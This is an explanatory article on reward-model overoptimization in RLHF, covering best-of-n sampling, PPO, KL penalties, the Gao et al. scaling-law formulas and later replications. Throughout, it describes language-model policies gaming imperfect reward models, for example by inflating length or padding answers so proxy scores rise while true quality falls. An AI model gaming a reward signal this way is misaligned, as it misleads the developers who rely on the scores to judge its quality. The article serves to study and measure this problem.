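# Reward-model overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and repeated training rounds

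## Reward models, two ways of optimizing them, and three ways of repeating the process

Developers want language models to give answers that people judge to be good, but human judges are slow and expensive. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements, and then tune the language model to score well on those predictions. The answers improve up to a point, but with further tuning they get worse while the scores keep rising. This failure is called reward-model overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Training a reward model and tuning a language model against it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still count it among the popular ways of controlling what language models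 do.

Developers often run the process several times, each time starting from something the last pass produced. Repetition could amplify the damage, eliminate it or let it accumulate, and the outcome depends a good deal on which parts they repeat.

### Training a reward model

A reward model usually starts life as a language model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, took a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries and added an output layer that produces a single number. Their training data were comparisons: a prompt x, two responses y₀ and y₁, and a record of which one a human labeller preferred. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952:

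P(y₀ preferred to y₁ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)))

Here R is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 3 means little by itself. Researchers therefore choose a zero point by convention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets it at the average score of the language model's responses before optimization.

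The trained reward model is only a proxy for human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity and to the small number of comparisons it has seen, which come from a rather narrow range of summaries. They released 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours to label, but these cover only a tiny sample of the summaries a language model could write. The labels are also noisy. Researchers on the project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so a reward model partly fits disagreement among judges.

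The *gold reward* is the standard that the proxy is meant to approximate. Measuring it with human judges is expensive, so many experiments simulate it with a larger reward model, which provides the comparison labels and later scores the results.

### Best-of-n sampling and the distance it covers

The language model being optimized is called the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, best-of-64 beat a version tuned by reinforcement learning in WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions. However, best-of-n takes n times as much work per answer as sampling a single response.

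Selection of this kind changes which responses come out, and researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that were rare under π₀. If the new policy is the old one restricted to a subset of responses, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's original probability. Keeping only the top tenth of responses, for example, gives a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues plotted their results against its square root, d = √KL, and later plots often use the same axis.

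For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone. Describe each response by its quantile u, the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score below it. A single random draw has a quantile spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then:

1. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the selected response's quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, where a single draw has density 1.
2. KL is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is log n + (n − 1) × (the average of log u).
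3. The average of log u is −1/n, so KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Nothing about the reward model survives in the answer. A good scorer and a useless one move the policy equally far, in different directions.

| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

Distance grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, so going from 16 samples to 60,000, a 3,750-fold increase, adds only about 8 nats. OpenAI's researchers wrote that, on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning began to lower true quality at around 10 nats. Reaching that distance by selection would take about 60,000 samples per answer, which few people would pay for.

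Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as an equality, is in general an upper bound on the divergence. It is exact only when the same response never turns up twice among the n draws; giving every distinct response a distinct score is not enough. In their simplest counterexample, the policy has two equally likely responses. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response, so it is small for long, varied answers. It matters for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at n of about 20. Published plots that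 rely on the formula therefore, if anything, make best-of-n look worse than it is.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. Experiments on overoptimization usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores the whole response, and PPO compares that score with an estimate of the policy's expected score on that prompt. The update makes the response's tokens (the word fragments that make up the text) more probable if the score is above the estimate and less probable if it is below. A clipping rule limits how far any one update can move the policy. This process repeats for thousands of steps.

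Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer variant of PPO, drops the separate network that estimates the expected score. It instead samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their average score, while keeping PPO's clipping. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, describe GRPO as widely adopted, so results from PPO come from an algorithm that is similar, but not always identical, to those now in use.

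Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The quantity the algorithm then maximizes is

R(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The second term, averaged over the policy's responses, is β times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues included it to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. The penalty is optional. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in most of their runs.

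PPO's clipping also restrains the policy, but it limits the step away from a recent policy, whereas this KL penalty limits the total distance from the original one. With β at zero, many small steps can still take the policy very far from the original.

### Distilling what selection picked

Best-of-n does not change the language model, so the gain disappears without the repeated sampling. Distillation makes the gain permanent by training the policy to produce in one sample what best-of-n would have selected from many. The basic version generates n responses per prompt, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes the policy on the kept responses as though they were human-written examples. Meta used best-of-n outputs this way for its Llama 2 models.

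*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, treats the task as matching the policy's probability distribution to the best-of-n distribution. Fine-tuning on winners minimizes the KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the policy, which tends to leave the policy spread too widely. Minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction can make the policy collapse onto a few outputs. BOND minimizes a weighted mixture of the two divergences.

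Distillation trains the policy on the selected responses, so developers can sample from the new policy, select again and distil again.

### Overoptimization and the proxy–gold gap

*Overoptimization* is the stage at which gold reward falls as the proxy score keeps rising. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy can earn excellent proxy scores even on new prompts, but those scores are an imperfect measure of gold reward.

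Length is the standard example of a feature that a reward model can learn as a stand-in for quality. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, which makes this easy to learn. Stiennon and colleagues tested their two reward models on summaries that labellers had edited to make small improvements. When the edit also shortened the summary, the larger model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human evaluators chose it about 76% of the time.

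Reward models still have a length bias, though some now penalize length instead of rewarding it. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, then padded the correct answers from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model did no better than chance at picking the correct answer at normal length, but picked it at a high rate once it was padded. Several newer ones scored padded answers lower, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length.

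Suppose a developer optimizes against a scorer that gives long answers higher scores. In this invented example, answers start at 50 words, with the proxy score and gold reward both at 0. Some tuning lengthens the answers to 200 words, and the extra detail helps, so the proxy score rises to 1.2 and the gold reward to 1.0. More tuning produces 600 words of repetition, which raises the proxy score to 2.0 but lowers the gold reward to 0.6. The *proxy–gold gap*, the proxy score minus the gold reward on a common scale, has grown from 0.2 at 200 words to 1.4 at 600 words.

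The gap between the proxy score and actual quality opened while the answers were still improving, so a gap shows that the proxy overstates quality but not that tuning has become harmful. Overoptimization in the strict sense began only when actual quality peaked, somewhere between 200 and 600 words, and a developer could not have detected it from the proxy score alone. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to this rise and fall, with different shapes for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning.

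### Three kinds of repetition

A *round* is one cycle of generating responses, scoring or labelling them, and retraining the policy, the reward model or both. Writers use "iterative" and "iterated" for procedures that differ in ways that affect overoptimization.

In *fixed-reward rounds* the policy changes and the reward model stays the same. The iterative version of BOND, for example, distils best-of-n from an anchor policy with a small n, such as 2, makes the newly trained policy the next anchor, and repeats. In the ideal case, repeated best-of-n amounts to best-of-n with a larger n. No new human judgements are added, so the reward model's errors persist from round to round.

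*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes *retrained-reward rounds*. Each round samples pairs of responses from the latest policy, labels them, trains a new reward model on the new comparisons alone or together with the old ones, and optimizes a policy against it. A policy that has changed a lot produces text unlike anything in the original comparisons, and the new labels are meant to update the reward model for such text.

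That leaves the choice of where the policy starts. With a *policy reset*, each round's training begins again from the original supervised model. Old habits in the policy disappear, and the only things that carry over are the data and whatever the reward model learned from them. The alternative is to *continue from the last policy*. This keeps the gains already made, but it keeps the bad habits as well, and Wolf and colleagues warn that later training may fail to remove them. Distance from the original model also adds up. (There are intermediate schemes that start from a blend of old and new parameters.)

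Continuing from the previous round's policy also changes the effect of a KL penalty. If developers measure the penalty against each round's starting policy, the policy can stay close to that starting point in every round and still end up far from the original model.

### What worsening, resetting and compounding would look like

Suppose we plot gold reward against KL divergence from the original supervised policy. In round one, gold reward rises from 0 to a peak of 1.0 at 20 nats, then falls to 0.7 at 60 nats, where training stops. (These numbers are invented too.) The damage is the drop of 0.3 from the peak.

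The damage *resets* if round two undoes it and then overoptimizes again. If the policy is reset between rounds, the second curve starts at the left edge and lies on top of the first, with the same peak and decline. If the policy continues from round one, the second curve starts at 60 nats and 0.7, and has to climb back to about 1.0, as the new reward model stops rewarding the old fault, before it turns down again.

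The damage *worsens* if a round of the same size does more harm than the one before. After a policy reset, the second round's curve might peak at 0.8 and fall to 0.3 by 60 nats, and the third round's curve might be lower still. Past the early rise, the proxy–gold gap at any given KL divergence is wider in each later round.

The damage *compounds* if losses carry over and add up. A continuing policy might start round two at 0.7, never regain the old peak, and finish at 0.4 after another 60 nats; round three would take it to 0.1. The policy loses the same 0.3 in each round, but the total loss keeps growing, so the graph looks like a descending staircase. In fixed-reward rounds, the rounds should together trace a single curve, with any round that starts past the peak continuing the decline.

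Compounding is harder to spot after a policy reset because it would look like worsening on the graph. Every curve returns to the origin, so an error can carry over only through the reward model and its data. Each curve could also lie above the last, which is what developers hope for when they pay for new labels.

These comparisons depend on measuring KL divergence from the original model. If a plot's horizontal axis shows divergence from the start of each round instead, a policy that continues from the previous round appears to begin at zero every time, and a stepwise decline across rounds can look like a series of restarts from the original model.

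## The two curves measured with a simulated judge

Gao and colleagues measured curves of this kind for a single round of training. They covered many reward models and measured precisely enough to fit equations to the curves. They used a simulated judge because neighbouring points on a curve differ so little that people would have had to make many judgements for each point.

### How the experiment worked

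The judge, or gold model, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters on human-written demonstrations. These were the starting policies.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model scored both. The response with the higher score became the preferred one. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back a tenth for testing.
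3. They trained proxy reward models on the remaining 90,000 comparisons. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (Two smaller ones hardly beat chance, and the researchers dropped them.)
4. They optimized a policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by PPO with no KL penalty, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

The labels were all-or-nothing, so a response that won narrowly got the same label as one that won easily. The researchers also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier. Because all-or-nothing labels leave a proxy's scores badly calibrated, the researchers rescaled each proxy after the experiments to match the gold model's win probabilities on held-out pairs. Without this adjustment, the gap between proxy and gold scores would partly reflect arbitrary units.

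The researchers computed the whole best-of-n curve from one large batch of responses per prompt. For each n smaller than the batch size, they averaged over the possible subsets of n responses, which is much less noisy than drawing a few subsets at random. Averaging can't reduce the noise when n equals the batch size, because the only subset is the whole batch and each prompt has a single top-scoring response.

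### Two formulas for gold reward

An earlier result suggested which horizontal axis to use. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the reward model's score rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence during training. There is a simple reason to expect this for small changes. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the policy hasn't moved, so it grows with the square of a small change, while reward usually grows in direct proportion to it. That straight line described the proxy score. Gold reward bends, and Gao and colleagues found that it bends differently for the two methods:

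Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average gold reward, measured from zero at the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. This β is not the weight on the KL penalty, which is usually written with the same letter.

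The researchers found both formulas by trying different shapes on their data rather than deriving them from a theory, so it matters how well the formulas predict data that played no part in the choice. For best-of-n, they chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), before running the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula predicted the new results well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked them against the later part. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later part when they chose the shape.

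They also tried other shapes for reinforcement learning, including d(α − βd^γ), which has a third coefficient γ to fit. Setting γ to 1 gives the best-of-n formula. The best fits to the reinforcement learning data had γ close to zero, where the power law behaves like a logarithm, so they used the logarithm, which has one fewer coefficient. The two published formulas therefore differ in form only in the term subtracted inside the parentheses, which grows in proportion to distance in best-of-n and much more slowly in reinforcement learning.

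### Where the curves peak and where the gain is gone

The best-of-n formula is αd − βd², whose slope is α − 2βd. The slope reaches zero at d = α/2β, and putting that value back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/4β. Gold reward is back where it started when βd = α, which is twice as far out as the peak. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

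For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that point the bracket in the formula, α − β log d, equals β, so the peak height is βd. Gold reward returns to zero when log d = α/β, where d is e (about 2.72) times its value at the peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
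| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| d where the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL there, as a multiple of KL at the peak | 4 | about 7.4 |

Some invented coefficients illustrate the difference. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a height of 1.0 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a height of about 0.9 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

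| KL (nats) | Samples best-of-n needs | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | −0.53 | 0.90 |
| 64 | out of reach | – | 0.67 |
| 148 | out of reach | – | 0 |

With these numbers, a developer using best-of-n reaches the peak with 147 samples per answer but would need 24 million to lose the whole gain. The compute needed for sampling makes the worst part of the curve impractical to reach. The decline is gentler under reinforcement learning, but a developer can get far into it just by letting training continue.

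Dividing each curve by its own peak removes α and β. At s times the peak's distance, best-of-n gives a fraction s(2 − s) of the peak reward, and reinforcement learning gives s(1 − log s). Stopping at half the peak's distance, which is a quarter of its KL, keeps 75% of the peak reward with best-of-n and 85% with reinforcement learning. Going to twice the peak's distance leaves 0% with best-of-n and 61% with reinforcement learning. If the formulas hold, a developer who can't measure gold reward loses less by stopping too early than by overshooting by the same factor.

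The position of the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β move it a long way. In the invented example, cutting β by a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.15, moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises its height from 0.9 to 1.55. The same proportional cut for best-of-n moves the peak only from 4 nats to 7 and raises its height from 1.0 to 1.33. A modest error in fitting β can therefore put the predicted peak of a reinforcement learning run far from the actual peak.

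### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. The coefficients changed smoothly, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in the proxy's size. For both methods, β fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, α changed so little that a single value worked for every size. By the formulas above, a lower β with the same α means a later and higher peak, so a developer with a larger reward model can optimize further and gain more. The smooth trends also let the researchers predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size.

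More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance on held-out comparisons, and optimizing against them gained little. To test whether the proxies simply needed more training steps, the researchers trained them on the same comparisons four times over. This did not change the gold scores. Training once on four times as many different comparisons did substantially better.

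| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons (random guessing gives 0.693) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, seen four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.655 |

Larger proxies improved faster beyond the threshold but did not reach it much sooner. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the researchers thought it might be an artifact of their set-up. They also suspected that held-out loss alone determines how well a proxy stands up to optimization, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss, but they found only weak evidence for this. If this is true, it would be useful, because researchers can measure held-out loss without optimizing against the proxy.

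They could not find a simple rule for how α and β change with the number of comparisons. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found one for the height of the peak. Their experiments used the same kind of design with newer models: a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before.

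For the smallest proxy, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation, the plain logarithm 99.0%, and a straight line in the number of comparisons 57%. Aouad and colleagues could statistically distinguish the rule from the plain logarithm only with the larger proxies. Their rule has no flat stretch at the start, even though their smallest training sets had far fewer than 2,000 comparisons, so the threshold may be specific to the older models. They increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts. They also tested an idealized version of reinforcement learning by reweighting the sampled responses, but they did not train any policies with PPO.

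### Larger policies and KL penalties

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger policy overoptimizes sooner, as it might if it were better at finding flaws in a reward model. They compared their two policies against a proxy of 12 million parameters. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started at a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same proxy–gold gap. A proxy of 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The researchers acknowledged that two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. The larger policy is also small by today's standards.

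The result for KL penalties is more surprising, because developers add the penalty partly to prevent overoptimization. In one set of runs, the researchers varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same with or without it. Stopping a run without the penalty earlier would therefore have given the same gold reward.

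At the same KL divergence, penalized runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalized runs, so the gap between their proxy and gold scores was wider. The penalized and unpenalized policies were evidently different policies with the same gold reward. In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues guessed that the cause was the extra training steps a penalized run takes to reach the same KL divergence. They said they trusted this result less than their others. They had seen it again in other environments, but it did not appear with some other hyperparameters (settings of the training algorithm).

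Like a KL penalty, PPO's clipping slows the policy's drift from its starting point, but it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did. The researchers did not know why. The penalty had no benefit over stopping early, but this was tested in only one set-up, with clipping already in place, so the experiment doesn't show that KL penalties are useless in general.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare the two methods

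In the worked example, reinforcement learning needed five times as much KL divergence as best-of-n to reach its peak. The example's coefficients are invented, but Gao and colleagues also found experimentally that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize.

Best-of-n picks from responses sampled from the starting policy, so it stays close to that policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO starts each update from the policy that the last update produced. If every step adds about the same amount to d, the KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, which is roughly what the researchers saw in runs without a penalty.

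Some of that movement may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose that a policy begins 1% of its answers with the word "Certainly", and that training makes it begin every answer that way but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, as much as best-of-n would produce with 270 samples, yet the proxy score and the gold reward could both be unchanged. A harmful change can also produce very little KL, because KL is an average over prompts. If, on one prompt in a thousand, a policy starts always giving a response that it used to give once in ten thousand times, the KL is less than 0.01 nats, however harmful that response is.

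This inefficiency belongs to PPO as people run it, not to reinforcement learning in principle. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, describe the policy that earns the highest possible proxy score within a given KL budget. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by an exponential function of its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

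π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(c · R(x, y))

The constant c increases with the budget. By definition, no method, including best-of-n, can get a higher proxy score than this policy at the same KL. Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n comes close to it for long responses, assuming that the model chooses each token independently and that the score is a sum over tokens. These are strong simplifications, and real language models satisfy neither. Still, the proof makes it less surprising that a method as crude as best-of-n does so well. If PPO gets a lower proxy score than best-of-n at the same KL, it must have failed to find the best policy available to it.

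KL distance is still a good scale for comparing runs that use the same method. The fitted curves matched the data closely, and policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same KL distance. But a developer can't use a best-of-n curve to choose a safe KL distance for a PPO run. At 16 nats in the invented example, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning has not yet reached its peak.

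### The same results with proxy score on the axis

The proxy score is the other measure of how hard someone has optimized, since both methods try to raise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. For a given rise in proxy score, they gave broadly similar gold rewards, with the same pattern of rise and fall.

Some differences remained. Early on, reinforcement learning had the wider proxy–gold gap, so it needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold reward of best-of-n. Later it overtook best-of-n and peaked at a higher gold reward. In this experiment, then, the method that used KL less efficiently also reached the better policy. (In the worked example best-of-n has the higher peak, but only because of the coefficients chosen for it.)

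Using proxy score as the axis also affects the comparison. The runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores for the same gold reward, so the penalty would appear to make results worse on this axis, although it made no difference on the KL axis.

### Limits of the formulas and of the judge

The reinforcement learning formula makes implausible predictions close to the starting policy. As d shrinks towards zero, its slope grows without limit, implying infinitely fast improvement at the start. Below d = 1 the logarithm is also negative, so a larger β raises the predicted gold reward. Since α is about the same for every proxy, the formula predicts that the smallest and worst reward models, which have the largest β, would be the best ones to use for very short runs. Gao and colleagues warned that the formula probably doesn't hold near zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the problem,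 but they found that version substantially worse at predicting the later part of the curves, so they kept the formula that worked at larger distances, where overoptimization happens.

Neither formula describes the proxy score well. Proxy scores eventually rose roughly linearly with d, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly, and for both methods the fits underestimated the scores at larger distances. The experiment therefore provides a usable formula for gold reward but not for the gap between proxy and gold scores.

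The researchers mostly left PPO at its default settings and say that other settings might produce different trends. All the fitted curves come from InstructGPT's prompts and models. Results in the WebGPT environment looked similar by eye, but the researchers did not report fits. They tested only single rounds, although they used the reinforcement learning formula to make a prediction about repeated rounds.

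The curves are also averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can look quite different. The paper gives one example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with the response that best-of-n selected at several values of n:

| n | Selected response, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a confused answer about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
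| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Gold reward rises, falls and rises again, with no single peak. The table also shows a weakness in the judge. The answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher, so the experiment counts the wrong answer selected from 30,000 samples as an improvement over the right one.

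A simulated judge makes the experiment possible, but the curves show only how far a proxy departs from that judge, which labelled the proxy's training data. They can't show how far the judge departs from what people want, which Gao and colleagues said in the forum discussion could plausibly be the larger part of the problem. The judge and the proxies were also all GPT-3 models, and the curves show no gap where they make the same mistake.

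In the conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the judge in size. The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, half as many as the judge. Part of the improvement with proxy size, one of the paper's main findings, may therefore have come from larger proxies being more like the judge, including its faults.

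## Later experiments that tested the curves

Gao and colleagues fitted their formulas to results from OpenAI's private models, using labels that always agreed with the judge. Researchers have since rerun parts of the experiment with open models, noisier labels, other training methods and problems whose answers a program can check. Few of them tested the formulas closely. Most found a rise and a peak, but several saw no fall within the range they covered.

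### Open models and noisy labels

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the judge was a 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each proxy learned from pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In many runs, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

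The replication reproduced the general pattern: gold reward rose and then fell, and larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. But the researchers fitted no formula, so the replication only loosely supports the shape of the curves. They found the fall under best-of-n hard to see without label noise, and attributed this to the limited n they could run. They stopped at 12,500 samples per prompt, about 8.4 nats, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts.

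Their PPO curves can't be compared directly with Gao and colleagues' either, because the researchers estimated KL divergence as half the average squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. This estimate approximates the true divergence when the policies are close but can greatly overstate it when they are far apart. If the researchers applied it to whole responses, a plotted value of 150 would mean a true divergence of at most about 17 nats.

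One experiment gives weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' guess that held-out loss alone determines how robust a proxy is to optimization. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies that differed only in their random seeds. With clean labels, the proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The evidence is weak because the losses differed only slightly, but a developer could not have used them to choose a proxy that would not overoptimize.

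### The reinforcement-learning formula without reinforcement learning

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting policy. A setting much like the weight on a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves from where it started.

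Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of the setting that limits KL for each method. Their gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate generally rose and then fell as KL grew, and policies with a looser limit on KL often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The largest model's win rate fell little or not at all under IPO.

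The researchers then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fit about as well. A quadratic in KL cannot reproduce the steep early rise that both of their formulas share. The comparison therefore supports using d as the horizontal axis, but it doesn't show which formula is right.

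### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues, who found that the peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, also derived that rule from a simple model. In the model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain in gold reward over the starting policy is at most

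σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part that depends on data follows in three steps:

1. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. On average, at most 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt.
2. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns only the average reward.
3. The policy can therefore do no better than find the best of roughly 2pM responses. The largest of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average response.)

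The limit on KL gives a separate ceiling, σ√(2K), and the lower of the two applies. Aouad and colleagues also showed that a developer can get near the combined ceiling by picking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once, which gives a complete ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks about 775 responses. Replacing M with its square root halves the logarithm, so for large M the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. Ignoring constants, the attainable gain grows like √min(log M, K).

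Under this law, K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the available gain unused, while a larger one exceeds what the comparisons can support and may lead the policy to exploit the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means ten times as many samples. Because p is unknown, the law gives the increase in K but not its starting value. For 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, but only 5.7 nats if one in a thousand is.

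Under the law, gold reward rises and then plateaus, but never falls. In the proof, the proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy with a higher average proxy score therefore has a higher average gold reward, and a larger KL budget can't lower it. When gold reward does fall in practice, the cause must be a proxy that makes worse use of its data.

For the experiments, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 responses to each prompt, and the judge labelled them in pairs. The researchers tested each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses apiece, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They then fitted a straight line to these peaks, first against √log M and then against alternatives such as log M. Some of the fits explained these shares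 of the variation:

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | clean | reweighting | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | reweighting | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| 4 billion | clean | reweighting | 97.0% | 96.3% |

Over all ten combinations of size, labels and method, the square-root rule explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, plain log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The two rules are hard to tell apart over this range because log M only roughly doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, as M goes from 600 to 300,000. Plotted against log M, √log M differs from a straight line between its end points by at most about 4% of the total rise. The experiment therefore gives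 strong evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, but much weaker evidence for the square root.

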